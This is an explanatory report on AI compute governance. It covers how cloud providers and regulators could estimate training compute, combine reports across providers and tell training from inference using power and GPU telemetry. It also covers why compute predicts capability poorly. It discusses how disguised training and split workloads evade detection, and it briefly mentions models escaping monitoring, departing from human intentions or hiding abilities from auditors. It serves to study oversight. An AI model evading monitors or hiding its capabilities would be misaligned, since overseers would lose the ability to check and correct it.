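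A developer can avoid this problem by estimating training compute another way. For many language models, it is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trained on). The 6 comes from two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token, and needs adjusting for other designs. It also avoids the problem of number formats, because the Commission counts an operation as one operation whatever its precision, and the developer can count operations from the model's design without knowing how fast the chips ran.

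The cloud provider does not know P or D, but a regulator could compare the two methods. Suppose the tenant declares one model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that training. If the provider measured an average utilisation of 40% with 16-bit numbers, the machines performed about 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves 3.2 × 10²⁵ unexplained. Experiments, failed runs, recalculation and inference could easily account for the gap, and so could a second model that the tenant had not declared. The comparison would not show which of these was the cause, but the regulator could ask the tenant to explain the gap.

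The Commission accepts some imprecision from developers too. A developer must document its assumptions, and its estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. Under this rule, a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, although the upper end is above the threshold. A provider's estimate will usually be less precise. For the tenant, going from 25% to 50% utilisation doubles the total, and changing the number format can double it again.

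The 10²⁵ threshold may change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. That would shift cloud providers' attention from customers with a few thousand H100s to those with tens of thousands.

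### Work that no single provider sees

A provider can measure only the compute used on its own machines. It can add up a customer's usage across several accounts or several of its own data centres if it knows that the accounts belong to the same company. Heim and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward, but think it is much harder when the work extends to other providers.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to split their work between compute providers. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several companies, since one supplier may not have enough chips available at the right time and price. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one provider, generates synthetic data with 2 × 10²⁵ at another, and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for post-training in its own data centre. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but both providers could report their shares accurately without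 having any reason to think it had passed 10²⁶.

The largest gap in measuring compute use is the developer's own data centre. Ansari rates billing records and similar data as the most readily available form of monitoring, but adds that each provider's data covers only its own computers, not those a developer owns. For those, a government depends on the developer's word or a separate inspection. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK, and the US under Executive Order 14110 all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

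Resellers can cause a developer's compute use to be undercounted or overcounted. If the hardware's owner records the usage under the reseller's name, that usage may be left out of the developer's total. If the owner and the reseller both report the same chip-hours under the developer's name, the total will be too high.

Compute records are also split between countries. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, commented on a proposed US rule that would have made providers report large training runs by foreign customers. They pointed out that it could not reach foreign providers and would not apply to the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. They also feared that it would encourage developers to move their work abroad, and advised the US to persuade its allies to adopt similar rules first. Developers could also split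 work among providers to stay below a threshold, a recognised weakness of compute accounting that Feldgoise and Dohmen also raised. Heim and colleagues expect this to be difficult at the largest scale because few providers have enough chips.

Somebody would therefore have to combine the reports. Providers could in principle exchange information, but they are competitors. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could raise antitrust problems and reveal commercial secrets, and suggest a technical system for exchanging the information privately. A more obvious solution would be a central body, such as a government agency, that could receive each provider's figures without showing them to the others.

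Such a body would have to recognise the same developer in different providers' records, even when the names on the contracts differ, and count chip-hours only once when a hardware owner and a reseller both report them. It would need every provider to use the same conventions for peak speed, number format and utilisation, because two providers with different defaults could report totals for identical work that differ by a factor of two or more. It would also need older records, because under the Commission's rules the total for a model that starts from existing weights includes the compute used to produce those weights, and that training may have taken place at another provider a year earlier.

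Providers would also have to report customers at some fraction of the threshold. If they report only customers who exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with them alone, the body will receive nothing about the developer in the example, whose largest share with any one provider was 7 × 10²⁵. Egan and Heim have proposed a similar system within a single provider, which would track chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the limit. A reporting floor of one tenth of the threshold would cover customers with about 3,800 H100s for 90 days, including many companies that never come near the threshold itself. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate how fast a customer can compute, as well as the total, because a very large cluster rented for a few weeks may have hosted one part of a longer run.

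With all of this in place, the body would have an upper bound on each developer's rented compute. It would still not know how much compute went into any one model, because only the developer knows which workloads belonged together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to narrow this down by subtraction. Each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

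The tenant's lease is 30,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 64.8 million chip-hours. If the tenant could account for 55 million of them to a verifier's satisfaction, 9.8 million would be left. Even at the H100's peak 8-bit speed, those hours allow at most 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the tenant could not have trained an undeclared 10²⁶ FLOP model on this lease. The calculation would also have to cover the tenant's other leases and its own machines. Scher and Thiergart add that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, so registries limited to the biggest sites might not be enough. They are discussing agreements between rival states, where the incentive to cheat is greater than in most domestic regulation.

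Before the verifier can accept the 55 million hours and subtract them, it needs some evidence of what the chips were doing during that time, such as training a model or serving one to users.

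## Telling model training apart from other work

Workload classification can help a verifier check a customer's account of how it used its chip-hours. It relies on the fact that training, unlike most other work, makes hardware repeat the same cycle of steps.

### Why training leaves a physical pattern

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

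The weight update appears as a brief, easily recognised dip in the current the chip draws, probably because the chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguished training from other work more than any other feature did.

Training on a large cluster adds another cycle to the power draw. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works on different examples. At the end of every step, the groups exchange results to keep the copies identical, and every chip has to wait for the slowest one. The whole cluster therefore alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use published figures in which calculation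 fills 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. They measured a power swing of only about 0.4% on a single A100 GPU, which has no other chips to wait for.

The exchanges also show up in network traffic. *LLMPrism* sorts chips into jobs by which ones send data to each other, then separates two kinds of traffic. Chips that hold successive layers of one model pass each other small messages of constant size, while chips with copies of the same layers exchange large volumes at the end of each step. On a production platform, the tool correctly identified every training job from one minute of traffic, including on clusters with 2,880 GPUs. This is good evidence that the pattern is visible at scale in a real data centre. However, the platform's users were colleagues and partner organisations with no obvious reason to hide anything, and the tool had to tell training jobs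 from one another, not from inference.

Inference usually has no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive irregularly and the server reshuffles its batch at every step. It also has two phases that load the chip differently: calculation speed limits how fast the model processes a prompt, and memory speed limits how fast it generates an answer. Processing prompts is very similar to the forward pass of training, so a snapshot of the hardware can make inference look like training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A provider therefore has to look at how the measurements change over time.

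### From measurements to a decision

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort things into categories. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that any recent Nvidia GPU can supply: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out. Their software takes each reading once a second without measurably slowing the customer's work.

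The software cuts these readings into windows of, for example, 30 seconds and turns each window into 166 numbers called features. Some features are simple averages and ranges, while others measure how regularly a signal repeats. A "random forest" of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, then votes on how to classify the window. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment, a first vote decides whether the work is AI and, if it is, a second decides whether it is training or inference. For the second vote, they removed absolute levels such as average power so that the trees would rely on the shape and rhythm of the signals rather than on how much power a particular chip draws.

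The result is a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the provider acts. A regulator searching for a secret training run might choose a low threshold and accept false alarms, while a provider that doesn't want to accuse its own customers would choose a higher one.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a longer procedure that includes a classifier. The provider would list which of its hardware configurations could efficiently train a leading model, which may be only a handful. It would run or simulate known workloads on each and use the measurements to set thresholds or train a classifier. Providers with similar hardware could pool their measurements. Customers who wanted one of these configurations would have to pass an identity check and declare what they intended to run. The provider would then compare the declaration with the classifier's result and follow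 up where the result was uncertain.

The declaration makes the task considerably easier. The provider only has to decide whether the measurements fit one stated activity, rather than identify an unknown workload from everything a customer might do with a GPU.

### The MIT Supercloud result

Heim and colleagues supported their proposal by citing 95% accuracy in classifying jobs from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. The data came from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, and contains 3,430 labelled jobs with readings of GPU activity, memory, temperature and power. Tang and colleagues got up to 93% accuracy from one minute of readings per job. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached 95% in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by dividing each whole recording into equal parts and using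 the averages or the spread of the readings in each part.

The classifiers in these papers were built to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network a job was training. All 3,430 jobs in the labelled data were AI training jobs that the researchers had run themselves. Rahman and Tajdari cite Tang and colleagues as showing that machine learning can be distinguished from other computing, but the data included no other computing, so the classifiers did not separate training from other work.

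The 95% accuracy figure may also be somewhat too high. One job could produce several recordings, one for each GPU, and neither paper describes keeping all of a job's recordings together in either the training data or the test data. If some jobs had recordings in both, the classifier was tested on jobs it had already partly seen in training. Heim and colleagues raised other doubts, including about the standardised software and the small number of hardware set-ups. They also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

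### Experiments on chips and in simulation

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work, which is the distinction that regulators care about. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200: 867 runs of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. Overall, the classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's examples and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was still at least 99.4%, which suggests that a provider would not need to retrain the classifier for every new chip.

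The largest machine in the experiment had eight GPUs, and the largest model trained on it had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many simultaneous users, which is a big part of what a real cloud does. They expect training across many machines to be at least as distinctive, because it requires so much communication. That seems likely given the traffic patterns *LLMPrism* found, but nobody has tested their classifier on a cluster of thousands of chips.

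Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models absent from its examples. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%. Such fast sampling was mostly unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

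All the training in this experiment was fine-tuning of existing models, and all the inference was prompt reading, so the categories are narrower than their names suggest. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings of the same type of GPU. One labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows but missed one hidden training run completely. The test is not a clean comparison, because Kimpson's equipment and workloads differed from theirs in several ways. However, a provider's customers will differ even more from the recordings used to build any classifier.

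A data centre's own power meter gives much less detail, since it covers many chips at once and takes far fewer readings. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether those readings would be enough to detect training, using simulated data because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Their method looks for the once-a-second cycle and follows it as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Methods that looked for a fixed frequency did much worse. The detection rate of one fell from 98% to 23% when the simulated rhythm drifted as a real one might.

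The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A provider that records power once a minute for its electricity bill would therefore need to replace or reconfigure its meters. The simulation uses published figures for training, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real measurements, so the 1% false-alarm rate is less reliable than the detection rate. The method also detects any steady cycle of the right kind, so a customer using a trained model to process a large archive of documents in regular batches could trigger it.

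### Checking work against a declaration

Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that inspectors could record the "signatures" of permitted work on an operator's own chips and later flag anything that departed from them. Kimpson tried this in November 2026 with 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200 running a small language model (168 million parameters). The declared work was generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. He fitted his detector only to recordings of these three activities, so it had no examples of training.

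The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. Only about 29 minutes were inference, and although the detector raised no false alarms in that time, the result is statistically compatible with as many as six an hour.

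An alarm from this detector means that the work was undeclared, not necessarily that it was training. The detector was in alarm almost constantly during harmless non-AI work that the declaration had left out. It also depends critically on good reference recordings. In one case where the recordings omitted a declared activity, the detector sounded the alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. In another, it raised no alarms and so missed every hidden episode. With a reference recorded in a single session, it flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the detector on known training.

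This method suits a site with a short list of permitted activities, such as a data centre whose operator has promised to run only inference for a few models. It would suit a typical cloud customer much less well, because a developer's researchers may start hundreds of different experiments in a month, and each new kind of work would need its own reference recording. Heim and colleagues use broader categories, which require less work from the customer but make the check less strict.

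### Disguised training and who controls the machines

A customer with a strong financial or political motive might try to disguise its training, and all four of the 2026 experiments measured how well detection held up against disguise. Most of them assume that the party running the hardware is hiding something, which is the situation an inspector enforcing a treaty would face. A cloud provider, however, usually controls the building, the meters and the network itself, and needs to check a customer who is using them.

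| Experiment | Source of the measurements | Who might be hiding training | Detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Real GPUs, in single machines of up to eight | A cloud tenant, or the operator | 92% on average for disguises absent from the classifier's examples; 43–87% when the hiding party knew how an earlier version worked |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One real GPU | The operator | At least 99% for three kinds of disguise; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
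| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation of a data centre | The operator | As low as 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs within a day |
| Kimpson | One real GPU | The operator | At least 99.9% of windows with sound reference recordings; 0% with some faulty ones |

Disguising training also makes it slower and more expensive. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective disguise in the simulation required 93% more compute to reach the same result, although Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters. For a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, overhead of this size would deter many developers, though not a determined government.

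These rates are much better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they judged that classifying chip activity from power use was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. Their concern still applies, because the 2026 experimenters devised the disguises themselves, and a state could put far more effort into devising them.

A more ordinary obstacle for a cloud provider is getting access to the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the physical machine's operating system. On a bare-metal rental, the customer also controls the operating system, so the provider would have to fall back on power and network measurements. The cluster-scale evidence for those measurements comes from a simulation and from a platform with cooperative users. If the provider and the developer belong to the same company, the provider is in the position of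 the uncooperative operator, and a regulator would want its own meters.

### False alarms when training is rare

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if few jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and correctly passed 96.9% of the others (its specificity). Suppose that these rates also held for whole jobs, and that a provider ran 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 100 were training (both counts are invented). The classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and 3.1% of the 9,900 other jobs, or about 307. Only about a quarter of the 406 flagged jobs would be training.

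In the experiment, 97% of flags were correct, because about 62% of the runs were training. A provider cannot apply that figure to its own customers without knowing what share of their runs are training.

The problem shrinks if the provider looks only at large customers, as Heim and colleagues recommend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of the 10,000 jobs use clusters big enough to matter and 20 of those are training. The classifier would find nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about one of the other 30, so a person would have about 21 cases to look into, which is easily manageable.

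Long jobs pose a different problem because the published error rates are for 30-second windows. A 90-day inference job contains 259,200 such windows, and at the same error rate the classifier would flag nearly 8,000 of them. The provider therefore needs a rule for combining windows. Kimpson and colleagues accumulated evidence over a day, and their test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated day-long runs without hidden training. This works best when errors are independent, but if one customer's inference resembles training, it will probably do so all day.

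The combined figures can still help with the subtraction method. Suppose the tenant with 30,000 H100s declares that 55 million of its 64.8 million chip-hours were inference. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would have required all 9.8 million remaining hours and at least 4.2 million of those declared as inference, even at the chips' peak 8-bit speed. If the declaration is true, the classifier should wrongly label about 1.7 million of the 55 million hours as training. If 4.2 million of them were undisguised training, it should label about 5.7 million as training. The verifier could tell these cases apart if the error rate from the eight-GPU machines also held on the tenant's cluster, but not if honest inference there could produce false alarms anywhere between 3% and 10% of the time.

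### What the label "training" leaves out

Even a correct label does not identify the model, its data or its purpose. A model of a given design goes through the same steps whether it learns from children's stories or from virology papers, and the power meter gives similar readings in both cases. The label also does not establish that a new model exists. One of Kimpson's runs performed all the calculations of training but discarded every update, and his detector still flagged it as training. The MIT experiments suggest that telemetry can reveal something about a model's design, but only when the design is one of a few dozen that the classifier has examples of.

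A regulator might at least want to know which kind of training took place. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, pre-training, enhancement (which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and deployment, and they expect scale to help distinguish them. They judged that classification was likely feasible only for large-scale pre-training and inference. The 2026 experiments include no reported test of whether a classifier can separate pre-training from fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari put both in one category, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no pre-training.

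Ordinary fine-tuning may be hard to tell apart from pre-training because both consist of the same forward passes, backward passes and updates. Kimpson and colleagues simulate fine-tuning at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second and training at 0.5 to 1.5, but these ranges overlap, and they are inputs to the simulation, not results. In practice a provider would rely on the size and duration of a run. A run on 20,000 chips for two months is probably pre-training, but this rule will become less reliable as developers use more of their compute on later stages of training.

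Reinforcement learning is harder still to identify. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software then adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment involves a backward pass. If the same chips do both, the measurements will alternate between two patterns. If separate machines produce the attempts, most of the cluster may look like it is serving users, and the provider would need to link those machines to the ones that update the weights, perhaps from the network traffic between them. The published workload lists for these experiments include no reinforcement learning, so there are no detection rates for it.

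Ansari warns that training and inference are converging, so regulation may no longer be able to rely on the line between them. The European Commission's 10²⁵ FLOP count already includes some inference, namely the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A provider that reported only the hours its classifier labelled as training would omit that compute.

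## Why the amount of compute does not reveal what a model can do

Suppose the provider's records and a classifier showed that the tenant with 30,000 H100s had used almost all of its 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train one model. The government would next want to know what that model can do. Many rules use the size of a training run as a partial answer. Good evidence supports this approach, although that evidence has weakened as developers have relied more on post-training.

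### Why more compute usually means a better model

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers measure its error with a number called the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models and more compute.

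Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the shape of this curve. They fitted a formula with P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

L(P, D) = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Researchers still use the formula, for instance in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

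Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or both, and the loss will fall. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

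Models with a lower loss also tend to be more capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that a linear formula using pre-training loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in capability scores among 19 reasoning models with public weights. Up to GPT-4, the most capable models were generally those trained with the most compute.

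Knowing only how much compute a customer used would still give a regulator some useful information. For example, a customer who rented a total of 10²² operations almost certainly did not train a leading general-purpose model from scratch.

### Why the loss does not settle any particular task

The provider knows at best the product of P and D, but models with the same product can differ in capability depending on how developers balance the two. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × P × D gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so a provider that had hosted both runs would have recorded roughly the same amount of work. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5%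 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, beating Gopher by more than seven points.

Knowing the model's loss would help, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may depend on very little of that text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the test text concerns virology, and that a developer reduces the loss on those tokens by 0.5. This is a large improvement, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.65, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.00005, too little to notice.

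A dangerous task may also require many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 independent steps about 12% of the time. At 97% accuracy per step, it will complete them about 54% of the time. A gradual improvement in prediction can therefore cause a sudden improvement at a task, and it is hard to predict the loss at which this will happen. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

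### Algorithms and data

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Took Less than 10²⁶ FLOP to Train* (2026, in Chinese), these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms. His figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only most of the models.

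A customer's total spending is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the tenant's entire 90-day lease would cost about $130 million, or 1.3% of that sum, yet it would supply enough compute for a training run of close to 10²⁶ operations.

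A single conversion factor, such as counting one operation in 2026 as several from 2023, would not fully correct for better algorithms, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which one design saves about 10% of the compute on a run of 10²⁰ operations but is four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A regulator would need a different factor for each scale and each design, and a provider doesn't know which design its customer uses.

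Data quality has a similar effect. tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that models from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.6, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed at least as well. Better text towards the end of training, examples written by other models, and human and AI feedback all contributed to this. Billing records don't show the quality of the data a developer trains on.

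### Post-training, and a comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3

Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss at all. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into an internal capability score and has applied it to some of OpenAI's models. Jike Manshenghuo (2026), in *Why Can't Pre-training Loss Guard against the Misalignment Risks of Reinforcement Learning?*, lists the scores beside the losses, in Chinese:

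| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. The main difference is that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with extensive reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four models but scored 12 points below o3.

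OpenAI has not published the compute for these models, so a comparison has to rely on estimates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times that of earlier models. If GPT-4's pre-training took one unit of compute, GPT-4.5's took ten. If o3's pre-training took no more than GPT-4's, which is plausible given its loss, and OpenAI then used another full unit on reinforcement learning, o3 took at most two units, a fifth of what GPT-4.5 took. o3 was clearly the more capable model, so under these assumptions a regulator that ranked the two by FLOP would have put them in the wrong order.

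The gap of 12 points is substantial, equal to about ten months of progress at the recent rate. The best score on a similar index from Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The two scales are probably close, judging by Epoch AI's scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

Anthropic's Claude models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Among the 19 models Ivanov studied, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. This estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval is 4.8 to 9.0 points), and Ivanov doubts whether it applies to closed models.

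Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to Ansari. A customer can download a powerful open-weight model and fine-tune it in a job so small that the cloud provider would barely notice it.

### Learning from other models, and more computation at inference

Distillation also weakens the link between a model's capabilities and its own training compute. Ansari notes that a student model can achieve comparable results with substantially less compute than its teacher, and so may stay below a legal threshold. In effect, much of the compute behind the student's capabilities was used to train the teacher. The European Commission's count leaves out that compute, so the student's total can be low even when everybody follows the rules.

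A finished model can also become more capable without further training or any change to its weights if its user gives it better tools or more time. Tools such as a web browser, a search engine and software for running code let a model look up facts or check its own work. Extra time lets it reason for longer or make several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, a user who can recognise a correct solution will get at least one from 50 attempts about 92% of the time.

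Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws assumed capability would come from larger pre-training runs just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. The user may also run the model at another provider or on its own machines, where the company that hosted the training would not see the computation used for this reasoning.

### How testers measure capabilities

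Testing a capability means running the model on tasks that require it. For cyberattacks, testers might give the model a simulated network to break into and the software a human attacker would use, then score what it achieves over several attempts. For biology, they might ask questions that only an experienced laboratory worker could answer, and compare the model's answers with those of specialists.

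Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, the effort to draw out its best performance. Testers rewrite instructions, add tools, allow more time and sometimes fine-tune the model on similar tasks. The time allowed can change which model appears better. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticises the usual tables of test results for ignoring how long each model is allowed to think.

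A high score is good evidence that a model has the capability, at least if the answers were not in its training data. A low score is weaker evidence, because better elicitation might have raised it. For this reason testers need more than a chat window. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. A compute provider has very little of what such work requires:

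| What a test needs | What a provider usually has |
|---|---|
| The weights, or the ability to send the model queries | A stored copy of the weights that it has promised not to open or cannot decrypt |
| Test sets, including secret ones that no developer can have trained on | Public test sets |
| Specialists in fields such as virology or computer security to write tasks and judge answers | Staff who run data centres and defend networks |
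| People who can elicit a model's best performance | AI researchers, at a few of the largest providers |
| Accelerators to run the model | Plenty of them |
| The customer's permission, or a legal duty to test | Usually neither |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably assemble a capable testing team, since they develop models themselves. But developing models also makes them competitors of the customers whose models they would test, so those customers would have good reason to refuse testing. A smaller provider would not have this conflict, but it would have to hire nearly all of its testers. A provider can access a model more easily when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's own interface, but it would still need test sets, specialists and permission to test.

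### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the leading developers discussed whether one simple measurement could replace much of this testing. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the training of ever better predictors as the main source of AI's progress, and the other techniques mostly as ways of harnessing it. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

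Pachocki published a chart of the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The chart plots the models by date rather than by compute, so it does not show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs.

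Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first-named author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objected to it as the basis for a limit. Phoenix Technology's *Anthropic Responds to the Idea of an AI Speed Limit* (2026), in Chinese, sets out his three reasons:

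- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- A developer could make the figure worse at almost no cost without making the model any weaker.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions.

He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to escape monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

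The first objection has the best support, since Ivanov's data also back it. If closed models behave like the open ones, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a considerable slowdown, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the cap despite its gaps in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They think competent auditors would usually notice gross manipulation, but the auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and might have to train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

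Comparing companies is harder, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz explains that scores depend on the text used and on how each model divides text into tokens. The choice of text may be the smaller problem. After correcting for differences in tokens, Ivanov got similar results with web pages, code and a mixture of texts. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily make a shared dataset.

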